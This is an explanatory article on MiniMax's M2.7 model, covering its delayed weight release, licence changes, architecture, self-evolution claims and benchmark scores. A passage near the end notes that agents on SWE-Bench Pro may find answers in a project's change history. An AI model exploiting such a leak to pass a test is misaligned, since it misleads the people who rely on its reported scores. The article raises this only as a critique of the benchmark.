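# MiniMax M2.7: weights withheld in March 2026 and released in April

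## MiniMax and its model releases before M2.7

MiniMax M2.7 is a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code in reply to written requests. It was made by MiniMax, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Shanghai. On 18 March 2026 the company began selling online access to M2.7 but did not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It published them in April, under a licence that forbids commercial use without the company's written permission. The delay drew attention because MiniMax had let anyone download its recent language models, and Chinese AI companies were generally known for doing the same. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026), published while the weights were still private, calls M2.7 the company's "first proprietary model". Whether that description is accurate depends on what MiniMax had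 released before and on the meaning of some terms that press coverage tends to use loosely.

### Weights, APIs and open source

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines AI weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model.

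M2, the model from which M2.7 descends, has 230 billion parameters, according to MiniMax. It uses only about 10 billion of them, called the active parameters, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). In this design, known as a mixture-of-experts, the model contains many sub-networks and uses a few at a time. All 230 billion parameters must still be held in memory, where they take up about 230 gigabytes at one byte each. That is too much for a laptop, but a mid-sized company could run the model. Four Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, are enough to serve M2 efficiently, according to figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in VentureBeat's *MiniMax-M2 is the new king of open source LLMs* (2025).

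Most customers instead pay to use the model through an API, which lets their software send text to a model on someone else's servers and get text back. They pay by the token. At M2's launch, MiniMax charged $0.30 per million tokens sent and $1.20 per million received. For light use this is far cheaper than buying four H100s, and the customer doesn't have to run them. However, the seller keeps the model, and the customer receives only its answers.

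A buyer who has the weights, unlike a renter, can run the model offline. Confidential documents then stay on the buyer's own computers, and the model keeps working if the maker or a government cuts off the service. The maker also can't withdraw a version that customers already hold, or alter it without telling them. Buyers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to change the weights. Some makers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they decide what is possible and keep the result.

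When a model's weights are public, even customers without their own hardware can change suppliers without rebuilding anything, because hosting providers (companies that run other firms' models on their servers and sell access) can all offer the same model. With a closed model, whose weights the maker does not publish, customers have to accept the terms of the maker or its approved partners. CIW pointed out that firms with workflows built on M2 and M2.5 would have had to depend on a Chinese company's service to upgrade to M2.7 in March, with no option of hosting the model themselves. Access to the weights also mattered to some hobbyists and small teams. In a discussion on MiniMax's page for M2.7, one user wrote that many people with 200 to 400 gigabytes of graphics memory liked the company's models because they were among the best of that size.

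The terms "open weights" and "open source" can be confused. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence allows. Open source is a stronger claim. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms practical, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

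Very few commercial models meet the second requirement, and MiniMax's do not. For M2.5, the European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* (2026) lists public weights but no training data, and a code repository with no training code. The Open Source Initiative objects that publishing only the weights leaves outsiders unable to repeat the training or find out where a bias entered. Developers and journalists, though, usually call a model open source if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose, including a commercial one. People argue over whether MiniMax's models are open source in this looser sense, and the answer depends on the licences.

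### The company

Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded MiniMax in 2022. The company sells text, video, speech and music models. According to CIW, it had 27.6 million monthly users across more than 200 countries and earned over 70% of its revenue outside China, with about 20% from the United States. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, two months before M2.7.

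Language models are only one part of MiniMax's business, but they made the company's name among programmers, mainly through M2. On Artificial Analysis's combined index of ten tests, MiniMax reported a score of 61 for M2, the highest of any open model at the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, from a better-known Chinese rival, scored 57, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which is closed, scored 69. Two successors, M2.1 and M2.5, followed within four months. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in published software, MiniMax measured 69.4% for M2, 74.0% for M2.1 and 80.2% for M2.5. The company published the weights of each model while it was new, rather than after it had stopped earning money.

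### The release record up to M2.5

| Date | Model | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01 | Published | MiniMax's own, with limits on use |
| June 2025 | M1 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2025 | M2 | Published at launch | MIT, later modified MIT |
| December 2025 | M2.1 | Published | Modified MIT |
| February 2026 | M2.5 | Published soon after launch | Modified MIT, with a separate model licence alongside |

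MiniMax's licence for MiniMax-01 is the oldest in the table and one of the strictest. It covered a text model and a second model that also handles images. Companies whose products had more than 100 million monthly users needed MiniMax's permission, which it could refuse at its sole discretion. Anyone who offered a product based on the models had to display "Built with MiniMax AI". The licence prohibited military use, as well as using the models or their output to improve another large language model. The Open Source Initiative's first freedom is to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, so MiniMax-01 was open weights but not open source.

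M1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, came five months later. *MiniMax-M1* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls it "open-weight", a more careful term than "open source". This time, though, the licence did meet the legal requirements for "open source", because M1 was released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use.

Sources disagree about M2's licence because MiniMax changed the label on the model's page on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish weights. The label was at first Apache 2.0. An early revision, MiniMax's *update README*, changed it to MIT, a short and very permissive software licence. MiniMax's *Update LICENSE* then replaced MIT with the current label, "modified-mit", and a link to a new text. CIW and NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2* (2025), an entry in the chip maker's catalogue of models that dates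 the weights to 27 October 2025, both give the licence as MIT, which was the page's label around the launch.

The modification to the MIT license is small. A later file of the same type, which MiniMax prepared for M2.7 but did not use, contains the full standard MIT text and adds only that anyone who uses the model in a commercial product must prominently display the model's name on the product's user interface. A business could therefore sell what it built with such a model without paying MiniMax or asking permission. The Open Source Initiative has not approved the text, so a purist would not call it open source, but in practice it differs from MIT only in requiring this credit.

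MiniMax released M2.1 in December 2025 on the same terms, as NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.1* (2026) confirms. On the model's page, MiniMax wrote that it had built M2.1 to "shatter the stereotype that high-performance agents must remain behind closed doors". (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) MiniMax launched M2.7 less than three months after making that statement.

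M2.5 has two licences. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a reference page by a firm that studies AI hardware, notes that the label on Hugging Face is again "modified-mit" but that the model's repository contains a second document. In that document, dated 13 February 2026, MiniMax (2026) grants a free worldwide licence but forbids nine uses, including military purposes and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. It drops the user threshold and the ban on improving other language models that applied to MiniMax-01. The list of forbidden uses conflicts with the MIT text, which grants use "without restriction". The conflict hardly mattered for an ordinary company, which could sell a coding assistant based on M2.5 under either text, and NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5* describes the model as ready for commercial use.

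MiniMax had begun to tighten its license terms before M2.7, moving from plain MIT to MIT with a credit line, and then to a credit line plus a list of prohibitions. Through all these changes, companies could still make money from the models without asking permission, at least if they were below MiniMax-01's threshold of 100 million users. MiniMax removed that right with M2.7.

The release of weights had also slipped a little. MiniMax launched M2's API and published its complete weights in the same announcement. When M2.5 came out, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum started a thread titled *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*. The wait was probably short, since SemiAnalysis reports that MiniMax created the Hugging Face repository on 12 February, the day of the launch, and the model licence is dated 13 February. Still, anyone who looked for M2.7's weights on 18 March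 and didn't find them had some reason to think they were merely late.

### Was M2.7 the first model that MiniMax held back?

CIW said that M2.7 was MiniMax's first proprietary model and that the company had kept weights closed "for the first time". Both statements are wrong if taken literally.

MiniMax's language models before MiniMax-01 were called "abab", and the company appears to have offered them only through its API and its own apps, without releasing their weights. None of MiniMax's ten collections on Hugging Face has that name, which is weak evidence alone but fits with the absence of any known abab download. MiniMax says its slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", dates from its founding, so the slogan cannot have meant open weights in those years.

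The case is clearer for video. On 31 July 2026, months after M2.7, MiniMax released H3, which takes text, images, sound and video as input and makes clips of up to 15 seconds. TMTPost's *MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线*, a Chinese business press article from August 2026, describes H3 as the company's first open-source multimodal generation model. If that is right, every earlier model behind Hailuo, MiniMax's video service, was closed. "Open-source" is a loose description even of H3, because its licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, as the hosting provider Atlas Cloud points out. The speech models also seem to have been available only through the API, but this is less certain. One of the Hugging Face collections is called MiniMax-Speech, and it may contain weights or only test data or papers.

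Even if CIW's claim covers only recent language models, there is a likely exception. OpenRouter's *MiniMax M2-her*, an entry on a marketplace for access to many companies' models, describes a large language model in the M2 family, judging by its name, for role-play and conversation with fictional characters. Design for Online's *MiniMax M2-her*, a listing drawn from OpenRouter's data, gives its release date as 23 January 2026, nearly eight weeks before M2.7, and names MiniMax as the only provider. This suggests a closed model, since outside hosts tend to pick up a popular family's weights once they are public. No weights have appeared under the name M2-her either. It is very likely, then, that MiniMax had already sold one M2 model only through its API, and that few people noticed because it was a niche product.

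The claim is true in a narrower form. M2.7 was the first new version of MiniMax's main general-purpose language model since MiniMax-01 to go on sale with its weights withheld for more than about a day. The previous five, released over thirteen months, had all come with weights that anyone could download. MiniMax had followed this policy for a little over a year, in one of its product lines, and interrupted it from March 2026 until April.

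## What happened between 18 March and mid-April 2026

M2.7's weights stayed private for about three and a half weeks. For most of that time, people who followed MiniMax closely expected the company to publish them, though they had little evidence that it would.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March | MiniMax starts selling M2.7 through its API and its agent product |
| About 22 March | Reports spread that the weights will follow, perhaps in two weeks |
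| Early April | CIW publishes its article on the end of China's open-source era |
| 5 April | The two weeks run out with no weights and no explanation |
| 12 April (11 April in the United States) | MiniMax publishes the weights |
| 13 April | Ryan Lee of MiniMax defends the new licence on X |

### The launch

MiniMax introduced M2.7 on Wednesday 18 March in a long post on its website, which ended by announcing that the model was "now fully available on MiniMax Agent and the MiniMax API Platform". MiniMax Agent is the company's own AI assistant. In the post, MiniMax did not promise to release the weights or explain why they were unavailable. The only download it offered was the code for OpenRoom, a demonstration program in which users talk to characters in a visual setting.

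CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026), a news report from the same day, lists the same two routes and calls the second one MiniMax's "open" platform. Chinese technology companies commonly use "open platform" for a site where outside developers get API access, and the term does not imply open weights.

VentureBeat's launch-day article was more explicit, describing M2.7 as "proprietary for now" and as not available for offline or local use "yet". Both qualifiers left room for a later release, but VentureBeat did not attribute them to anyone at MiniMax. It quoted Skyler Miao, the company's head of engineering, only on how MiniMax had trained the model to plan and to clarify what users want. No launch-day promise by MiniMax or its staff to release the weights is known.

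MiniMax gave one hint in the launch post that it might release the weights. It wrote that M2.7's score on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, was "the highest among open-source models". Read literally, this counts M2.7 as open-source, though nobody outside the company could download it that day. Other writers seem to have found the phrase awkward. VentureBeat changed it to "open-source-accessible models", and CIW later wrote "open-API models". The wording is too loose to count as a commitment. MiniMax may already have been planning to publish the weights, or someone may have reused a phrase from the launches of M2 and M2.5.

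Some readers assumed that the model was open. Latent Space's *MiniMax 2.7* (2026), an issue of a daily AI newsletter, has "SOTA Open Model" in its headline (SOTA means "state of the art"). The newsletter also summarised the reaction on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own hardware. One commenter there evidently expected to get the weights, because they worried about how well M2.7 would perform after quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller machine.

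The model's wide availability probably added to the confusion, because a model offered by many companies usually has public weights. Latent Space listed OpenRouter, Vercel, Ollama's cloud service and several coding tools among the places that offered M2.7 at once. These firms were presumably passing their customers' requests on to MiniMax or running the model under a private arrangement. VentureBeat reported the same price on OpenRouter as on MiniMax's own API, which is consistent with OpenRouter reselling MiniMax's service.

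### Traffic and rate limits

The launch of M2.7 set off a surge in traffic, and MiniMax responded with "dynamic rate limiting" at peak hours, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026). From the start, subscribers could send only a fixed number of requests in a given period, and VentureBeat listed 1,500 per five hours on the cheapest plan. A dynamic limit lowers that number when the servers are busy. CnTechPost did not report when the dynamic limits began or how tight they were.

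Use of MiniMax's models was rising before the launch. On 9 March CnTechPost linked the increase to OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. An agent can send dozens of requests to finish one task, so fairly few new users can produce a lot of traffic.

Customers could not avoid the limits by moving to an independent host or their own machines, which they had been able to do with M2.5. Nobody at MiniMax is on record as saying that the company published the weights to reduce the load on its servers, though that may have been a reason.

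### Word of a coming release

The first reports that MiniMax would publish the weights date from about 22 March. *MiniMax M2.7, a Frontier-Class Reasoning Model, Is Going Open Weights* (2026), a short item on an AI news site, says the company confirmed this four days after the launch and that there was no release date. *r/LocalLLaMA Daily Update (24h, 2026-03-23 JST)* (2026), a summary of the Reddit forum, lists "MiniMax M2.7 will be open weights" as its first item.

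The only timetable comes from a weaker source. gentic.news' *Minimax to Release Open Weights in Two Weeks, Highlighting Chinese Startup Momentum* (2026) is an AI-generated article of 22 March, based on a post by the X account @kimmonismus: "Minimax open weights coming in 2 weeks." The article dates the post to May 2025 and does not identify the model. The post was very probably about M2.7 and the 2025 date a mistake, because the article came out on the day M2.7's release became news, and Latent Space had named the same account among those covering the M2.7 launch. The 2025 date is still possible, since MiniMax published M1's weights in June 2025.

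None of these reports quotes anyone at MiniMax, and they differ on how official the news was. gentic.news called it an announcement by the company, while AI-RADAR, an Italian site, described it as "not yet official" and leaked on Reddit. Most likely, an employee said something informally on X and others passed it on. If so, the coverage omits the employee's name and exact words, and the two-week figure is second-hand.

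The weights were still unreleased on 5 April, two weeks after 22 March. *MiniMax 2.7 Open Weights Still MIA Two Weeks After Announcement* (2026), from the same news site as the first confirmation, counts the two weeks from a post by MiniMax on X, which supports the idea that the company or one of its staff had said something around 22 March. It also reports that MiniMax had offered no official explanation for the delay.

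The same article makes a more doubtful claim, that M2.7 had "appeared on HuggingFace" without usable weights twelve days earlier, around 24 March. Hugging Face numbers discussion threads in the order users open them, and the first three in the model's repository are "niceee", "Thankyou for making this open source!!" and "Minimax 2.7 !!!!". If an empty page had been public for more than two weeks, someone would surely have opened a thread asking where the files were. MiniMax may have had the page up briefly, or with discussion switched off, but it is at least as likely that the claim is wrong.

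### When CIW's article appeared

CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* is undated, but its contents place it on or after 1 April and before M2.7's weights were released. It gives MiniMax's share price "as of early April 2026" as about HK$949.50. That is 475% above the offer price of HK$165, which matches the rise since the stock market listing reported at the top of the article. It also says that developers could not download M2.7, which stopped being true on 11 or 12 April.

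CIW's omissions point to the earlier part of that range. *MiniMax M2.7 matches GPT-5.3-Codex in software engineering tasks* (Çelebi, 2026) gives dates for two other releases from those days. Alibaba launched Qwen 3.6 Plus as an API-only model on 2 April, and Zhipu, a Chinese rival of MiniMax, released GLM-5.1 with open weights on 7 April. CIW mentioned neither. Qwen 3.6 Plus would have been excellent evidence for CIW's argument, yet CIW relied on VentureBeat's March reporting for Alibaba's plans. GLM-5.1 would have been awkward for the argument, since CIW cited another Zhipu model, GLM-5 Turbo, as a sign that the company was becoming less open. A writer can miss the news, so this is not proof, but the best estimate is the first week of April, quite possibly the first two or three days.

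By then, reports that MiniMax would release the weights had been circulating for well over a week, but CIW did not mention them. It cited VentureBeat on other points but left out the "for now" and "yet" in VentureBeat's article. CIW was correct on the day to describe M2.7 as a closed model, but public information did not justify presenting this as a settled change of strategy. There was also reason to be sceptical of a release, because the promise was informal and, after 5 April, overdue. The weights came out between a few hours and eleven days after CIW's article, depending on the exact day.

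### The release date

Published dates for the release differ. NVIDIA's catalogue lists 11 April for both Hugging Face and NVIDIA's own site. Çelebi gave 12 April, and CnTechPost reported that MiniMax announced the release "on Sunday", which was 12 April. One aggregator's date of 18 April can't be right, because Çelebi's article about the published weights is dated 14 April.

Time zones explain the rest. In April, Shanghai is 15 hours ahead of California, where NVIDIA has its headquarters. Anything MiniMax put online between midnight and three in the afternoon on Sunday 12 April in Shanghai went up on Saturday 11 April in California. A comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, also fits this. In a copy of the site saved on 12 April, the commenter wrote that a discussion of M2.7 had begun there "yesterday".

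The repository's edit history doesn't show the hour at which the files became public, because it includes edits MiniMax made while the page was still private. One user linked to a version of the licence that he said dated from six hours before the public release. The files may have become public late on Saturday in China, with the announcement following on Sunday. Still, 12 April is the best date for the release in Shanghai time, 25 days after the launch.

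MiniMax published the weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. On the model's Hugging Face page, MiniMax changed its claim that M2.7 had the highest GDPval-AA score among "open-source" models to say "open-weight" instead, but it left the launch post unchanged.

CnTechPost named Huawei's Ascend chip business, the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads, NVIDIA and the hosting provider Together AI as partners that supported the model from the first day. NVIDIA published its own guide to running and further training it. Such support takes some preparation, so MiniMax had probably told these companies about the release, and perhaps given them the files, before that weekend. It is hard to judge how long before, because M2.7 has the same basic design as M2.5, which their software could already run, and the work may have taken only days.

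### Ryan Lee's account

The fullest statement about the decision by anyone at MiniMax came after the release. Ryan Lee, who handles developer relations, posted on X about the new licence, which requires commercial users to get MiniMax's permission. The post's ID, which encodes when it was sent, dates it to 13 April, shortly after 2 p.m. in Shanghai. Lee then joined an angry thread about the licence on the model's page.

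On Hugging Face, Lee told users that there had been "real internal disagreement over whether this project should be open-sourced at all". He wrote that he had pushed hard for it, and that the weights and licence together were "the best outcome I could get". He also asked for patience, saying that "mass backlash" would make it very hard for him to argue inside the company for the next open release, because the colleagues who had opposed this one would point to the thread.

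Lee was asking critics to go easier on the company, so he had a motive to stress the opposition he had faced. But an employee doesn't lightly tell the public that his colleagues wanted to keep a product closed, and his account fits the company's silence on launch day. If MiniMax had firmly decided before 18 March to delay the weights only briefly, it could easily have said so in the launch post.

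Lee did not say when the disagreement ended. If the reports of 22 March did come from MiniMax, the company had agreed in principle to publish within days of the launch, and something else took up the remaining three weeks. MiniMax may have been settling the licence terms, since it was still changing them in the last hours before the release. Or an employee may have spoken too soon, and people inside the company then reopened the question. Lee's comments are compatible with either explanation.

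## The model: design, test scores and price

MiniMax built M2.7 on the same network as M2 and M2.5 but changed how it trained the model afterwards. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report from May, describes the whole family. SemiAnalysis compared the configuration files of M2.5 and M2.7 and found them nearly the same. M2.7's improvements over M2.5 therefore come from further training, not a larger network. MiniMax credited some of that progress to the model itself. CIW wrote that M2.7 matched the top American models in software engineering at about a fiftieth of the price, but this is a stronger claim than the test results and price lists support.

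### Architecture

M2.7 passes text through 62 layers in sequence. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets the model use information from earlier tokens in the text. The second contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router scores every expert between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and selects the eight with the highest scores to process it. Each layer has its own router and experts, so a token passes through 8 × 62 = 496 of the model's 15,872 experts.

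The advertised sizes can be calculated from a few dimensions in the configuration file. Each expert consists of three grids of 3,072 by 1,536 weights, or about 14.2 million in total. The model's 15,872 experts therefore contain 224.7 billion weights, which is 98% of the 228.7 billion that SemiAnalysis reports for the published file. Attention adds 2.7 billion, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add 1.2 billion. For each token, the model uses 496 experts (7.0 billion weights) and all of the attention weights, which gives the 9.8 billion active parameters in MiniMax's report.

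This sum also suggests that MiniMax left three modules out of the download. M2.7 had these extra modules during training, and they guess several tokens ahead. The main model can check the guesses in one pass, which speeds up its output without changing it. Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the software running the model must support this. But the experts, routers, attention and token tables, with some small correction terms, account for every parameter in M2.7's file. The modules are apparently not included, so people who run the model themselves would have to do without the speed-up.

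MiniMax tested the choice of many small experts on a much smaller model, with 17.8 billion parameters, by comparing 32 large experts with 128 small ones at the same total size. With the small experts, the score rose from 19.6 to 24.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 29.7 to 32.5 on short programming problems. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

M2.7 attends to everything in its context, the text it can take into account at once, which is limited to 204,800 tokens or roughly 300 pages. Many developers save memory by restricting some layers to the most recent part of the text. MiniMax tried several versions of this and rejected them because they lowered test scores, mainly on long texts. On one test of finding words in a text of 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 90 to 72, while two similar tests at 32,000 tokens showed no loss. M2.7 reads and writes only text.

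MiniMax trained the model on 29.2 trillion tokens of text and code, then had it practise tasks. For programming, MiniMax collected pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and software agents rebuilt each project in a sealed environment. The model earned a reward for fixing a bug only if it made the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. For office work, MiniMax also trained the model on recorded work by unnamed "strong teacher models".

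### Who could run it

The memory a model needs depends on how many bits store each weight. MiniMax published M2.7 at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight. Users can quantize it to 4 bits, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

| Bits per weight | Sum | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 229 billion × 2 bytes | about 458 GB | A server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
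| 8 (as published) | 229 billion × 1 byte | about 229 GB | A server with four H100s (320 GB) |
| 4 | 229 billion × ½ byte | about 115 GB | Two H100s, or just about a desktop with 128 GB of shared memory |

M2.7 needs memory for each conversation as well as for its weights. Because it uses full attention, it stores 126,976 numbers per token, or about a quarter of a megabyte at 16 bits, so a conversation of the maximum length takes up 52 GB. Four H100s have about 90 GB left after loading the 8-bit weights, which is enough for one such conversation or for a dozen or more of 20,000 tokens. NVIDIA used four H100s to test M2.7, and Dell's catalogue lists six compatible server configurations, which use NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips or AMD's MI300X and MI355X.

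The small number of active parameters matters most to hobbyists. To produce a token, a computer has to read the active weights from memory, and on a desktop machine this usually limits the speed. At 4 bits, M2.7's active weights take up about 5 GB, so a machine that reads 250 GB per second could produce at most 50 tokens per second, which is faster than a comfortable reading speed. If it had to read all 115 GB of weights for each token, it could produce about two tokens per second.

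MiniMax has since moved to a much larger model, M4, dated December 2026. MiniMax says it has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. Its weights take up 2,740 GB at 8 bits, which requires 35 H100s, and even at 4 bits they require 18. Hardly anyone who ran M2.7 at home could run M4, even with access to the weights.

### The self-evolution claim

MiniMax titled its launch post "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution". The phrase refers mainly to an assistant for MiniMax's researchers and to an experiment in which M2.7 improved a coding tool. Both depend on a scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs the tools it calls and determines what happens after each reply. The same model can perform much better or worse with a different scaffold.

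The assistant worked with the reinforcement learning team, which handles the stage of training in which the model practises tasks for rewards. According to MiniMax, a researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the assistant, which looks up earlier research, prepares the data and starts the run. It then monitors the run, reads the logs when something looks wrong, fixes code and submits the fixes, while people step in for important decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 handled 30% to 50% of this workflow, and adds in the May report that an internal version of M2.7 wrote all of the assistant's scaffold.

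In the coding experiment, M2.7 had to make a model program better by changing an internal scaffold. It went through the same steps over and over, without human help:

1. Read the records of tasks on which the coding agent had failed, and look for the cause.
2. Plan a change.
3. Edit the scaffold's code.
4. Run the evaluation tasks again.
5. Compare the results with the earlier ones.
6. Keep the change or undo it.

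After more than 100 rounds, the score on MiniMax's internal evaluation sets had risen by 30%. During those rounds, M2.7 searched for better sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choices are and how strongly it avoids repeating itself. It also wrote more specific working instructions and added a check that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop.

These are sensible improvements that an engineer might well have made, but they did not change any model's weights. CIW conflated the two projects when it wrote that M2.7 "autonomously improved its own training process over 100+ iterations". Those iterations were on the coding scaffold. In the training work, researchers chose the experiments and made the major decisions.

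The 30% figure is hard to interpret because MiniMax did not report the starting score, the number of tasks, or whether it meant 30 percentage points or 30% of the starting score. It also did not say whether it measured the final gain on the same tasks that M2.7 had used to decide which changes to keep. If it did, some of the gain could be luck, because a hundred rounds give many chances for a high score. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 tasks half of the time. Its score will typically differ from 50 by about five points through chance alone. If someone ran this unchanged agent 100 times and kept the best result, that result would probably be around 62 or 63, an apparent gain of about 25%. MiniMax may have guarded against this by repeating its runs or using fresh tasks at the end, but it has not reported doing either.

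The figure of 30% to 50% has no unit. It could refer to hours, steps or jobs, and an agent that does half of the steps may save much less than half of the time if those steps are the quick ones. VentureBeat reported the figure as a share of M2.7's "own development workflow", which is broader than the daily routine of one team that MiniMax described. CIW was more careful and noted that the figure covered operational work, not half of the research.

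MiniMax also wrote in the May report that the gains from M2 to M2.7 on agent tests "already reflect" self-evolution. It did not train a comparison model without the assistant, so nobody can tell how much the assistant contributed. MiniMax wrote in the same report that scores rose most where it had added new kinds of training data, which is enough to explain much of the progress.

A third piece of evidence is easier to check because OpenAI made the test. MLE Bench Lite consists of 22 machine learning competitions in which an entrant builds a predictive model and wins a medal if it does as well as strong human competitors did. M2.7 had 24 hours and one modest graphics chip for each competition. After each attempt, it wrote notes for itself and criticised the result before trying again. MiniMax chose the final entry by its score on separate validation data, so luck on the final test could not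 influence the choice. Over three runs, M2.7 won 44 medals out of a possible 66 (66.6%), compared with 51.5% for M2.5.

In the launch post, MiniMax called that result second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 75.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 71.2%. The May report added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 72.7%, which moved M2.7 from third place to fourth, tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. M2.7 was evidently good at routine machine learning work, but the competitions did not involve improving M2.7 itself or any other large language model.

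### MiniMax's scores and its rivals'

MiniMax and most reporters put M2.7's score of 56.22% on SWE-Bench Pro ("SWE-Pro") first. In this test, a model receives a real software project and a description of a fault or a missing feature, and has to change the code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collects 1,865 such problems from 41 projects, including business applications and developer tools. Many require changes in several files and would take a professional hours or days. Automatic tests check whether the change works and whether it has broken anything else. When Deng and Da published the benchmark in September 2025, the widely used coding models they tested all scored below 45%.

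Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers a wider range of computer work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes 89 tasks, written and checked by people, in fields such as system administration, security and data science. The model gets a written instruction and a command line inside a sealed environment. It may have to compile a program, train a small model or repair a broken configuration. Tests then check the final state of the machine. M2.7 scored 57.0%, or about 51 tasks.

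MiniMax ran SWE-Bench Pro on its own machines and averaged four attempts. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, as the scaffold for every model except GPT-5.4, which it tested in OpenAI's program, Codex. For Terminal-Bench it gave the models two hours per task and a common scaffold, but copied some of the rivals' scores from their makers' reports. The table shows, in per cent, some of the results MiniMax published in May.

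| Test | M2.7 | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at the command line) | 57.0 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Multi-SWE-bench (repairs in several programming languages) | 52.7 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 49.0 | – |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole project from a description) | 39.8 | 26.6 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 46.8 | 35.9 |
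| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 77.8 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| Finance Modeling Pro (financial models in Excel) | 57.0 | 33.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 35.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 28.0 | 19.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 44.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.8 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

M2.7 matches the American models on SWE-Bench Pro, but all six scores lie within four points of each other. M2.5, whose weights were already public, scored less than a point below M2.7. M2.7's SWE-Bench Pro score made it look worth withholding, but this was the test on which it had improved least over M2.5. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved about 16 more of the 89 tasks than M2.7, which came last of the five new models.

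MiniMax's full table has 23 tests, seven of which the company designed itself. M2.7 has the best score on one test, Multi-SWE-bench. It beats Opus 4.6 on six tests, ties on one and trails on sixteen. This is a strong result for a model with 10 billion active parameters and a very low price. M2.7 is close behind the leaders of March 2026 on most kinds of work and well behind on some, particularly expert knowledge and using the command line. It improves on M2.5 most clearly in building whole projects and in office work, but is slightly worse on broad knowledge.

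There are also two reasons to discount the coding scores a little. MiniMax had trained M2.7 on large numbers of GitHub tasks with the same kind of automatic grading as SWE-Bench Pro, so the model had practised the test's format. Other developers do this too, but a score may then be a weaker guide to performance on programming work that looks different. A flaw in the benchmark may also have inflated results. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on another model, describes altering the official environment so that agents could not find the answers in the project's change history. MiniMax does not mention doing so. If it left the history in place, the rival models in its table had the same opportunity to find the answers there.

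### Independent results

Artificial Analysis published its own tests of M2.7 on 25 March 2026, a week after the launch. M2.7 scored 50 on the company's combined Intelligence Index, eight points more than M2.5, three more than Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the same as Zhipu's GLM-5. VentureBeat put it eighth in the world. These results support MiniMax's general claim that M2.7 was a real advance and one of the best Chinese models of the month.

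M2.7 changed most in how it handled questions it could not answer. Artificial Analysis asks models thousands of factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. M2.7's rate was 34%, down from 89% for M2.5 and lower than Sonnet 4.6's 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50%.

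The firm also publishes a combined score, which adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. M2.7 scored +1, up from −40 for M2.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that both models answered about 26% of the questions correctly. M2.5 guessed at most of the rest, whereas M2.7 declined to answer about half of all questions. M2.7's lower hallucination rate helps anyone who would have acted on the wrong answers, but it came from guessing less often, not from knowing more facts.

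GDPval-AA tests models on office tasks. Judges compare the work of two models at a time, and the results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. M2.7 scored 1494, up from 1203 for M2.5 but below Opus 4.6 at 1606 and GPT-5.4 at 1667. On the usual Elo scale, these ratings mean that judges would prefer GPT-5.4's work to M2.7's about 73% of the time, and M2.7's work to M2.5's about 84% of the time.

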